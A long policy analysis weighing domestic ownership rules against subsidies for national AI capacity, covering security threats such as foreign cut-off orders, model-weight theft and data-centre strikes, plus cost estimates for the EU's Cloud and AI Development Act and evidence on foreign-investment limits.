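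That argument justifies a modest, steady budget for one or two capable teams, but it is much weaker support for Korea's $3.5 billion, which has to produce a model that people would choose over Qwen or Claude. Deployment needs public money too, because a ministry cannot run open weights without chips and people who can repair the system at night. Bhashini, India's state-backed translation service for the country's many languages, helps citizens read government forms whether or not an Indian company trained the model behind it.

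## What domestic control does for security

Firms can turn down a subsidy but not a control requirement, so a government needs a stronger reason to impose the requirement. The usual reason is security, which covers several threats. A foreign government may order a supplier to stop supplying or to hand over data. Thieves may copy a model's weights. Suppliers may stop sending chips, spare parts or updates, and an enemy may attack a data centre. A developer's owners may sell it, or its staff may leave. The owner's nationality matters a great deal for some of these threats and hardly at all for others.

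### A foreign order to stop

Domestic ownership protects a customer only if the domestic firm holds the model as well as the servers. When Anthropic switched off two models under the June 2026 directive, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty to comply fell on the developer, so the platforms could not prevent this. A French-owned cloud company that resold Fable 5 would have lost it too. For the same reason, a customer that buys one American model through two cloud companies still has only one supplier.

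Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, storing an open-weight model locally, and regularly testing the switch between them. They estimate that domestic capacity to run such models for government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model is harder than storing it. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3.

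A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs American national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. President Trump's February ban on Anthropic's models showed that agencies can lose a supplier even when it is American-owned.

Customers who could fall back on an older model would still lose the newest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski call an older model "a floor, not parity". In tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. A defender whose tools had not improved in that time would face much stronger attackers. But most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor state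 gets more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

### A foreign demand for data

Domestic ownership helps because a domestic company with no American business is generally out of reach of the CLOUD Act. Encryption can give much of the same protection. If a hospital encrypts its archive and keeps the key, its cloud provider can hand over only unreadable files. A report by S&P Global, a financial information company, also stresses the control plane, the software that manages the servers. Either trusted local staff must run it, or the customer must have technical means to limit what it can do.

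Encryption protects stored files better than files an AI model is working on, because the data must be decrypted while the chip processes it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. Experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production.

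*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still had gaps in March 2026. The protection depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not promise that it will withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. A cloud provider that had to obey a foreign government would have that access. Local operators reduce the risk, but less if a foreign parent company can dismiss them. Domestic ownership therefore adds more security for a court that runs AI on sealed files every day than for an archive that only stores files.

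### Theft of model weights

RAND grades a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop. Its five security levels (SL) are unrelated to the EU's assurance levels.

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional attackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hackers
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states

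SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

Outsiders can only estimate developers' current security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a co-author of the SL5 standard guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, puts them at about SL3. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's standard for its more capable models covers criminals, insiders and states that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that develop new methods to attack one target.

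Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would keep weights on a network with no outside connection and sort staff into five tiers by what they can access. The task force has not settled whether companies can vet employees well enough without the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States.

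Ownership appears once in RAND's list, at SL4, as the vetting of investors and others with influence. This is sensible because an investor with a board seat could press for access, but the dozens of other items work the same way whoever owns the company. Domestic firms may find it easier to get help from their own security services, although foreign-owned American contractors can also handle classified information under a proxy agreement.

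Technical measures, such as a limit on how much data can leave the servers, can slow the theft of model weights. In RAND's example, no more than fifty researchers may each take out one gigabyte a month. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the model or less. For a private model as large as Kimi K3, a tenth is 280 gigabytes at one byte per weight. One dishonest researcher would need more than 23 years to copy that much, while fifty working together would need less than six months. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to research.

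The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about models from Meta and France's Mistral. Both developers were under domestic control.

The best-documented insider case also happened at a domestically owned company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of data centres that train large models. During that time Ding founded a company in China, and an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer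 convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). In August the judge overturned the espionage verdict for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The theft verdict stood, and in September he received a sentence of just under a year. Closer monitoring of uploads might have helped prevent the theft, but a rule about Google's shareholders would not have.

### A cut-off of chips, parts or updates

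No ownership rule removes a country's dependence on foreign chip supply, because no country makes the most advanced chips entirely by itself. Nvidia designs its processors in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, printing the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even the producer states rely on foreign lithography and Taiwanese fabrication. Even if the United States owned every developer and data centre on its territory, a blockade of Taiwan would stop most of its supply of new chips.

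A state cut off from new chips would keep improving its models but gradually fall further behind the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the state kept up with those methods, after two years it could train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. But the leaders would have the same methods, and if their spending on each training run kept growing at the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would be about twelve times higher by then.

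Software can fail much faster. S&P Global notes that vendors can suspend licences by choice or on their government's orders. Programs that check their licence online may stop at once, and programs without security fixes become easier to attack. A data-centre operator can prepare by stocking spare parts, buying licences that work offline and using open-source software, though stockpiled parts would not substitute for the next generation of chips. S&P Global warns that open-source software needs skilled staff and that a few contributors may dominate a project. A domestic operator helps here because its engineers would stay and could patch the system themselves.

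### An attack on a data centre

The Iranian drone attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026 disrupted banking, payment and delivery services across the Gulf. A nearby strike damaged the Bahraini site, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the attacks were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict.

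Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate clusters of data centres that can take over from one another. In April a second Bahraini zone failed, taking the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Amazon said the damage exceeded what its services were "designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). It had advised customers after the March strike to move to other regions, and most did so before April.

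Domestic ownership might have made the Bahraini site a less attractive target. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had attacked it because of its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", and the US military does run some of its work on AWS. But Iran was also attacking Gulf states because they host American bases, so a Bahraini-owned data centre might have been hit too.

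Copies in another country saved customers, and a strict data localisation rule would have forbidden them. The EU's proposed rules allow distant copies because they cover a whole continent, but in a country the size of Bahrain, a rule that data may not leave would have prevented them. The cheap remedy is to keep an encrypted backup abroad and the key at home. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's.

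Keeping more copies of the weights makes theft easier, however. RAND advises developers to keep weights in a few closely guarded places, and the draft SL5 standard would confine each group of machines that handles them to a single site. A backup also restores only files, not computing power. Chillers and generators stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that an attacker can take a site offline by hitting some of the chillers. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Building underground would cost more, whoever owned the data centres.

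### A sale or a departure

An ownership rule works well against a foreign takeover. Britain lost DeepMind to one, and Woodward and Rogoyski say the country now hosts no frontier developer, because DeepMind's parent is American and its best models are American products. Investment screening could also stop a similar sale today. Unlike an ownership rule, it applies only when a buyer appears, so it doesn't restrict ordinary investors the rest of the time.

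Neither tool keeps know-how in the country. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods behind the models. Some of these methods can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and the paper identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain them. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that each employee has only part of it, which also limits what a departing researcher can take to a rival. At the highest levels, developers would have to restrict travel, remote work and communication. Those measures resemble China's limits on its AI staff and would probably drive some researchers away. They also help little if a whole team leaves together.

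| Threat | Does domestic ownership help? | Cheaper measure | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign order to stop a service | Yes, if the firm also holds the model | Second supplier from another country; stored open weights and chips to run them | Access to the newest models |
| Foreign demand for data | Yes, if the firm has no business in that country | Keys held by the customer; local operators | Data that a model is processing |
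| Theft of weights | Slightly, by keeping out foreign investors with influence | Limits on access and outgoing data; staff vetting | Top-priority operations by capable states |
| Cut-off of chips, parts or updates | Hardly | Spare parts, offline licences, open-source software | New generations of chips |
| Attack on a data centre | Perhaps, if the owner's nationality attracts attacks | Encrypted copies abroad | Computing power at the site |
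| Sale or departure of a developer | Yes against a sale, no against resignations | Investment screening; dividing knowledge among staff | Teams that leave together |

### How a control requirement can weaken security

If a government excludes the largest foreign providers, its data and models may end up with firms that defend themselves less well. RAND thinks small and medium-sized organisations are probably better off relying on large, trusted security platforms than building their own. Storing weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets SL2's requirement for guarded data centres, whereas a developer using its own building has to arrange the guards itself. Small suppliers also have less influence on chip design. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers years ahead because security features take that long to build, but Nvidia has little reason to redesign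 its chips for a national cloud company that has a few thousand of them.

There is little evidence for this argument. RAND's remark is general advice and does not compare breaches at domestic and foreign providers. Attackers have also got into large companies' systems, including Microsoft's email and, reportedly, OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023. A breach at a hyperscaler can expose thousands of customers at once. Governments can also combine ownership rules with security standards, as the EU draft does by requiring cybersecurity certificates from level 2 upwards. If few domestic firms can earn the certificate, the result will more often be a shortage of suppliers than a supplier with weak security.

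Certificates don't address the risk of concentrating computing in one place. Britain's public AI computing capacity depends heavily on one supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts. An attacker trying to disable a national service like this would know which site to target, whereas a hyperscaler could move the work to another country, as many of Amazon's Gulf customers did. A government could spread the same chips over several sites. This would reduce performance only slightly when the chips just run models, but it would make training harder, because large training runs need chips that are close together.

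### A weaker service in a crisis

Supporters of control requirements reply that average quality is the wrong measure because a foreign government is most likely to cut off a service during a serious dispute, when the country needs it most. A weaker service that nobody abroad can switch off may therefore be worth more overall than a better foreign one.

A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a year has 335 ordinary days and 30 crisis days, and the service matters ten times as much on a crisis day. The best foreign service is worth 635 points if it always works (335 + 30 × 10), and a domestic service that is 60 per cent as good is worth 381. If the foreign supplier stops on every crisis day, its service is worth only 335, so the domestic one is better. If the chance of a cut-off in a crisis is one in two, the foreign service is worth 485 on average and is still the better choice.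 The domestic service is better only when that chance is above about 85 per cent.

A country can also use the foreign service and keep the domestic one as a fallback. This gets it 515 points when a cut-off is certain and 575 when the chance is one in two, which is better than either service alone, before the cost of keeping the fallback ready. The risk of a cut-off is therefore a good reason to have a domestic service, but a weaker reason to forbid the foreign one. This argument also covers only legal and commercial cut-offs, because an enemy can still bomb a domestic data centre.

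The calculation assumes that the fallback works on the first day of the crisis. After three years without real use, its chips would be old, its engineers might have left and nobody would know whether the software still ran. Domestic firms also cannot survive on customers who would use them only in an emergency. A government would have to pay them to stand by, as electricity grid operators pay power stations for spare capacity, or give them some of its everyday work.

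## What each approach costs, and what it does to investment

A domestic AI service requires a building, power and chips. An AI data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $40 billion, most of it for hardware. The 100,000-chip cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski describe would cost between $17 billion and $38 billion if scaled up to one gigawatt, so the $40 billion figure fits a site that buys the newest chips.

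The hyperscalers can afford several such sites a year. Fortune reports that for 2026 Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, as much as $740 billion, would pay for 18 one-gigawatt sites, though some of it goes on warehouses, offices and ordinary servers.

Much less domestic capital is available elsewhere. In Europe alone, American cloud providers invest about €10 billion a quarter in data centres, according to TelecomTV's *Europe’s sovereign cloud cheerleaders have their work cut out*. Copenhagen Economics (2026) counts more than €45 billion in investment announced by European providers for the coming years, which is about what the American companies invest in Europe in little more than a year. The total includes €20 billion from the software company SAP and €11 billion from Schwarz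 Group, the retailer behind Lidl.

The European Commission plans to expand data-centre capacity from 12 gigawatts today to between 32 and 60, which would cost €300 billion by 2036, according to the Belfer Center (2026). That works out at €6–15 billion per gigawatt. At $40 billion (roughly €35 billion) per gigawatt, the same money would build fewer than nine gigawatts, so the plan adds up only if most of the new capacity is for ordinary computing. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* gives a lower estimate of about €200 billion and forecasts that most of it will come from private investors.

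### A 51 per cent rule on a $40 billion site

To illustrate the effect of an ownership rule when domestic money is short, suppose a foreign company and some local investors plan a $40 billion site. Lenders supply 70 per cent, or $28 billion, which leaves $12 billion of equity. The local investors have $3 billion and the foreign company provides $9 billion.

The government now requires domestic investors to hold at least 51 per cent of the equity, which is $6.1 billion. If they cannot find more than $3 billion, that $3 billion has to make up 51 per cent of the total, so the equity falls to $5.9 billion (3 ÷ 0.51). The foreign company may invest only $2.9 billion, although it has $9 billion ready. If lenders still supply 70 per cent, the site shrinks to $19.6 billion, just under half the plan. In general, the largest possible site is

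S = D ÷ (c × (1 − L))

where D is the domestic equity available, c the domestic share that the rule requires and L the lenders' share of the cost. With these numbers, every missing dollar of domestic equity removes about $6.50 of construction.

| Case | Domestic money needed for the full site | Largest site with $3 billion of domestic money |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | $40 billion |
| 51% of the equity | $6.1 billion | $19.6 billion |
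| 51% of all financing, including loans | $20.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Foreign partner leaves; lenders still cover 70% | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| Foreign partner leaves; lenders cover only 50% | $20 billion | $6 billion |

A rule on all financing would be severe, because it would also require domestic banks to lend on a scale that few could manage. The last two cases are more likely. A company that has designed the site, ordered the chips and planned to use them itself may not want to be a minority shareholder in the site. If it leaves, the lenders lose the customer whose payments would have covered the interest, and they would probably lend less.

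Investors can reduce the rule's effect in two ways. The first is to borrow more. If lenders covered 85 per cent of the cost, $3 billion of domestic equity would support a $39 billion site, but a small fall in income could then bankrupt it. The second, which works only if the rule counts votes and not capital, is for the company to give domestic shares extra votes. With a little over three votes per share, the domestic investors' $3 billion would carry 51 per cent of the votes, and the site could go ahead at full size. As in the example of the invented developer with two share classes, a vote rule controls who makes decisions but not who supplies the money.

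The shortage also recurs, because chips lose most of their commercial value within a few years, and the domestic shareholders must then raise their half of the equity for replacements or let the site fall behind.

### What a subsidy would buy

The government could instead supply the missing $3.1 billion, either by buying shares itself or by lending the money to local investors on easy terms. Domestic investors would then hold the same 51 per cent, and the site would be built at its full size. The subsidy would be under 8 per cent of the site's cost and would allow $20 billion of construction that would otherwise not happen.

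The comparison makes the subsidy look better than it is. Foreign chip makers would receive much of that $20 billion, so the country loses far less of its own income when the site shrinks. Public money can also displace private money. If the local investors hear that the state will fill any gap and put in only $1.5 billion, the state has to pay $4.6 billion for the same result. Subsidising the majority stake also will not bring in a foreign company that refuses to be a minority partner.

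A subsidy lets the government reconsider how much control it needs. If it mainly wants the site to keep serving hospitals during a dispute, it could leave the foreign company in charge and pay for guaranteed capacity and a right to take over operations. Nobody would then have to raise $6.1 billion, but the takeover right would work only if local engineers stayed in practice.

For its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission modelled national project facilitators and fast-track areas, which it expects to cut the average time to build a data centre from 32 months to 18. An investor's expected annual return on a project would rise from 9.86 to 10.70 per cent. Investors told the Commission's consultants that they usually look for 7–9 per cent on finished, fully let sites and more on projects that still carry risk, where the benchmark is 10–13 per cent. A gain of less than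 one percentage point can therefore bring a project into that range. The Commission thinks this matters most for European sites of 5 to 25 megawatts, which suit pension funds and similar institutions. An ownership rule that raises costs or delays construction lowers returns.

### The cost of the EU act: €18 billion or €115 billion?

Because the Cloud and AI Development Act restricts purchases rather than ownership, its main cost is moving software from one provider to another. The Commission's upper estimate for public authorities is €18 billion over ten years. In autumn 2026 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of the act at €115 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for that study.

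| | European Commission, upper figure | ECIPE, central scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 2027 to 2036 | €18 billion | €115 billion |
| Who pays | Public authorities | Public bodies, €33.3 billion; private firms in critical sectors, about €80 billion |
| Moving and rewriting software | Up to €15 billion | €79.1 billion |
| Higher cloud prices | Discussed separately | €34 billion |
| Delayed benefits of digital projects | Not included | About €1.9 billion |
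| Share of uses at the two strictest levels | 10% | 20% |
| Gains | Savings of €21–61 billion for authorities | Not valued |

The Commission based its figure on the cost of moving one application, which is €20,000–50,000 for a small one, about €200,000 for a medium one and €500,000 for a large one. A mid-sized municipality with 60 systems to move would pay €4.7–6 million over five years, mostly for about 17 medium-sized applications. A large ministry would pay €16.6–18.6 million. In one real case in the assessment, moving a service with over 100 million visits a year took about 8,000 hours of work because engineers also replaced its proprietary software with open-source versions.

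The Commission's EU-wide estimate is €3–15 billion, or €0.5–2.3 million for each of 6,400 public entities. It counts only the critical applications that the act would push to the two strictest levels sooner than they would otherwise move. The municipality in the Commission's example would pay at least twice as much, because nine-tenths of its moves are to the two lower levels, which the EU-wide estimate leaves out. If all 6,400 entities paid what the municipality pays, the total would be €30–38 billion. That is close to ECIPE's estimate of €33.3 billion for public budgets, but it is certainly too high, because many entities already keep their data in the EU and would have little to move.

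The assessment also states that the act does not require any authority to move an existing service. This seems to conflict with the draft's twelve-month deadline for leaving a provider that does not meet the required level.

ECIPE's estimate is much more sensitive to one assumption. According to InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση* (2026), a Greek account of the study, the central scenario assumes that the requirements will reach a quarter of potential private cloud use in critical sectors such as banking and energy. The draft does not impose the requirements on these firms and only lets the Commission extend risk assessments to them. Without the private sector, ECIPE's total falls from €115 billion to about €35 billion. Its limited scenario comes to €35.6 billion and its broadest to €233 billion, and *Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe* notes that ECIPE presents none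 of the scenarios as a forecast.

According to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, CCIA Europe accused the Commission of omitting costs to public budgets, software adaptation and costs to private firms. The first accusation is wrong, because the Commission's €18 billion estimate consists entirely of costs to public budgets. The second is overstated, because the Commission did count software adaptation, though far less of it. The third is fair, because the Commission estimated only the staff time for broader risk assessments at 25,600 private firms in critical sectors, at €0.5–2.6 billion, and included nothing for firms that might then have to change provider. Adding the upper figures for private firms, cloud providers and the Commission's own expenses brings the official total to about €22 billion.

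The headline figure of €18 billion does not show the cost of higher prices. Brandsit's *The European cloud after the summer holidays* reports that the Commission's analysis found sovereign cloud services typically cost 10–30 per cent more than standard ones. It also cites a premium of about 15 per cent on six Amazon services. The Commission expects the public sector to spend about €4.5 billion a year on services at the two strictest levels by 2030, and a premium of 10–30 per cent on that is €0.4–1.3 billion a year. ECIPE's figure of €34 billion is much larger because it adds private firms and covers ten years of purchases.

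In a separate model of the whole economy, ECIPE estimates that EU output would settle 0.046 per cent, or about €8.5 billion, below the level it would otherwise reach. InfoCom warns against adding this to the €115 billion, because the two figures measure different things.

The burden would also fall unevenly. ECIPE finds that most services able to meet the strictest requirements are French or German, so smaller states would have to buy across borders, perhaps at higher prices. In July 2022 seven of these states (Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) jointly opposed a similar ownership requirement in the EU's planned cloud security certificate, according to EUISS's *Technical is political* (2025).

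### The savings, and the aim of a 30 per cent share

The Commission estimates that the act would save authorities €21–61 billion over ten years, enough to cover its costs. It attributes a significant part of the savings to joint purchasing. EU-wide tenders would handle 2 per cent of national authorities' cloud and AI purchases at first and 20 per cent after ten years, with discounts growing from 10 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent. The Commission also counts savings from greater use of open-source software. Neither saving can justify the ownership rules, because authorities could also get a discount from Microsoft by pooling their orders, and open-source software would save licence fees whoever owned the servers.

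Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* made the balance look even better by comparing these savings with costs of €0.8–4.4 billion. Those costs are for a voluntary scheme that the Commission also assessed. The compulsory scheme, which the draft adopts, would cost authorities €4–18 billion.

The Commission also wants EU providers to hold 30 per cent of the European cloud market by 2035, twice today's share. Without the act, it expects them to hold 10 to 17 per cent. The "optimistic" scenario of 17 per cent that Agence Europe contrasts with the target is the top of that range.

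The restricted part of the market is far too small to raise European providers' share from 15 to 30 per cent. The Commission expects the EU cloud market to reach €320 billion by 2030. The public sector buys 14 per cent of that and needs the two strictest levels for a tenth of its purchases, which comes to €4.5 billion, or 1.4 per cent of the market. Even if European providers won all of it from American rivals, they would gain less than a tenth of the increase they need. The rest would have to come from ordinary public contracts and private customers who are free to choose. Providers who spoke anonymously to the Commission do not plan on that. They expect sovereign services to bring in critical work that is not yet in the cloud, not to replace existing business.

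EuroStack, a campaign for European technology, cites a report by the consultancy Asterès that moving 15 per cent of spending to Europe by 2035 could create 463,000 jobs and improve the EU's current account by €100 billion over ten years. In Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe*, critics of the ECIPE study make the related point that Europe already pays billions a year to American cloud companies. Both groups are counting money that changes hands. Some of the 463,000 people would leave other jobs, particularly since the Commission reports a shortage of computing specialists.

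The European Commission quotes estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that are more useful for comparing policies. If Europe adopts AI widely and European providers earn most of the value, the gain is up to €480 billion a year by 2030. If Europe adopts AI equally widely but depends on foreign providers, the gain is about €375 billion. If adoption is low, the gain is €80–100 billion. On these numbers, European ownership is worth about €105 billion a year and wide adoption at least €275 billion. A rule that noticeably slowed adoption could cost more than it gained, though McKinsey's scenarios are rough and assume success on each point.

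### Two refusals and an approval

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments before a proposal goes ahead, examined the one for the Cloud and AI Development Act three times and rejected it twice. All three opinions are in the Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

After a meeting on 14 January 2026, the board found that the draft did not clearly define "sovereign" solutions or count the costs of adjustment, and that its ratios of benefits to costs were "not plausible". It also asked how the Commission had chosen its target for market share. Commission officials submitted a new version on 25 February, but the board again refused it because the benefits seemed too high and the cost of changing providers was missing. The board observed that the results depended on admittedly arbitrary assumptions, including the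 increase in market share and the price premium.

A second refusal is normally final, but officials can seek political guidance on whether to continue. They sent a third version on 30 April, and the board approved it in time for publication on 3 June. The board still wanted the cost of moving services included in the summary table, and a better discussion of whether the assumed split between the four levels was representative. That split is based on conversations with three public authorities, according to Agence Europe.

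The approval concerns the quality of the analysis and does not certify the €18 billion figure. The board's objections support part of ECIPE's complaint, since the second version lacked transition costs, but the published assessment includes them. The European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which contains the consultants' evidence behind the figures, came out on 11 August, about ten weeks after the proposal.

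### Evidence from earlier ownership limits

Economists have studied ownership limits in other industries for decades. *The Determinants of Foreign Direct Investment*, an OECD paper by Mistura and Roulet (2019), examined investment between pairs of countries. It used data on 60 economies from 1997 to 2016 and an index of how tightly each country restricts foreign investment through shareholding limits, screening rules and similar measures. A country that lowered its score by 10 per cent could expect about 2.1 per cent more foreign investment from each partner. The effect was larger in services than in manufacturing.

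That is a mild effect compared with the halved site in the worked example. If the relationship is linear, a country would have to double its restrictions to lose about a fifth of its foreign investment. But the average covers whole economies, where an investor who cannot find one local partner can look for another or choose an unrestricted sector. A gigawatt site needs billions of dollars from a handful of investors at once. Governments that loosen ownership limits also often make other reforms, which may explain some of the extra investment. The OECD result is therefore good evidence that limits deter investment, but weak evidence of how much they would deter in AI.

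China's joint-venture rules show what a country can get in return for restricting foreign ownership. For years, foreign carmakers could build cars there only with a Chinese partner that held at least half the venture. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2020) compared detailed quality ratings of vehicles and found that the Chinese partners' own models tended to be good at the same things as the cars from their joint ventures. This suggests that the partners learned from the ventures. The study also found that much of the knowledge spread through shared suppliers and workers who changed jobs, channels that did not depend on ownership.

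Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018) looked beyond cars in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*. They used official records of all international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007, about a quarter of the world's total. Technology reached the ventures, their Chinese parent companies and, on balance, other Chinese firms in the same industry. Firms that did their own research gained most. Foreign investors had chosen larger and more productive Chinese partners, so simply comparing partners with other firms would overstate the benefit.

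The lesson applies better to data centres than to models. A local partner's engineers can learn to build and run a large cluster by doing it, as Chinese workers learned to build cars. But foreign carmakers accepted the terms because they wanted a huge market that was hard to supply from abroad. A developer can sell access to its model over the internet without investing in the country, and a joint venture that only resells the service would learn little. A government could block the online service to force a deal, but its own firms would lose access to the model in the meantime. Very few countries have a market large enough for that threat to work.

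### What subsidies add to private investment

Studies of subsidies find more encouraging results for small firms than for large ones. *The Effectiveness of R&D Subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) combined 52 studies of research subsidies. On average, the subsidies did not displace private spending, but they did not draw in much more of it either. A euro of subsidy therefore buys roughly a euro of additional research, which is useful but far less than the multiples officials often announce.

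Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, studied British investment grants. Changes in EU rules raised the maximum grant rate in some areas and lowered it in others, for reasons unrelated to how local firms were doing. Where the maximum rate rose by ten percentage points, manufacturing employment rose by about 10 per cent. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies accepted the grants without expanding.

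Small grants can also help young firms find investors. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed early research grants from the US Department of Energy. A first grant, typically $150,000, raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

For AI, these results favour supporting start-ups like Motif in South Korea over giving discounts to companies already spending hundreds of billions. They apply less well to the EU's large projects, where private money is a condition of the award. When the EU approved €1.2 billion of state aid for cloud computing in 2023, it expected another €1.4 billion from private investors, according to ITPro's *The EU just launched a €1.2 billion cloud project*. The €1.4 billion is a forecast, and some of the 19 companies would have spent part of it anyway. The same doubts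 apply to the €20 billion of private money hoped for in the AI gigafactories.

Chip scarcity adds a problem that did not arise in the older studies. A grant for a factory usually leads to another factory, because builders and machine makers can take on more work. When chip makers have already sold all they can produce, a subsidised buyer may only outbid an unsubsidised one. The subsidising country still gets its data centre, which may be all its government wanted, but the world's total compute hardly changes and chip prices rise. If several governments subsidise at once, the chip makers collect part of each subsidy.

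## Effects on allies, trade and joint work on AI

Control requirements cause more direct conflict between governments than rival subsidies do, because a rule against foreign suppliers usually shuts out allied countries' companies. Governments that adopt such rules mostly say they are guarding against possible coercion by a supplier state.

### How a supplier's power drives customers away

The best-known account of this danger is *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Networks that carry money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the companies that run the hub and an institution with the legal power to give them orders.

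Their main examples are SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, and the internet. The United States and its European allies could use SWIFT both to collect data and to exclude countries, as long as they agreed with each other. American agencies could also collect huge amounts of data from internet companies, but in 2019 no American institution could make those companies exclude a whole country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took on that role for frontier models. The legal basis of its order was doubtful, but Anthropic cut off every foreign user the same evening.

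Farrell and Newman expect that using this power will weaken it. States stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each act of coercion adds to the drawbacks. When Washington excluded the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from its supply chains, Beijing began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Russia looked for other payment systems after Western governments threatened to remove it from SWIFT. Farrell and Newman think a break with Western Europe would do the most damage, because those allies control some hubs or could build substitutes.

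Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits this pattern, with a handful of products and cloud companies as the hub. The pattern describes the allies' position less well. No American ally hosts a frontier developer, so an ally that gives up an American model must use either a weaker one or a Chinese one. The allies' strength is further up the supply chain, in products such as Dutch lithography machines.

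Cost also limits how far a dependent state can go. A substitute is worth buying if

p × L > C

where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, L the loss that the substitute would prevent and C its yearly cost. Suppose a long cut-off would cost a country $2 billion. A fallback that runs open-weight models for $60 million a year and prevents half the loss is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 6 per cent a year. A national frontier programme that costs $1 billion a year and prevents the whole loss is worth buying only above 50 per cent. The loss is an invented figure, but the gap between the two costs is realistic, and it suggests that coercion will lead most states to prepare a fallback and keep using the American service.

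### Galileo, a substitute built by allies

Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less precise. Europe built its own system, Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that the possibility of losing access was enough to make even allies build their own systems.

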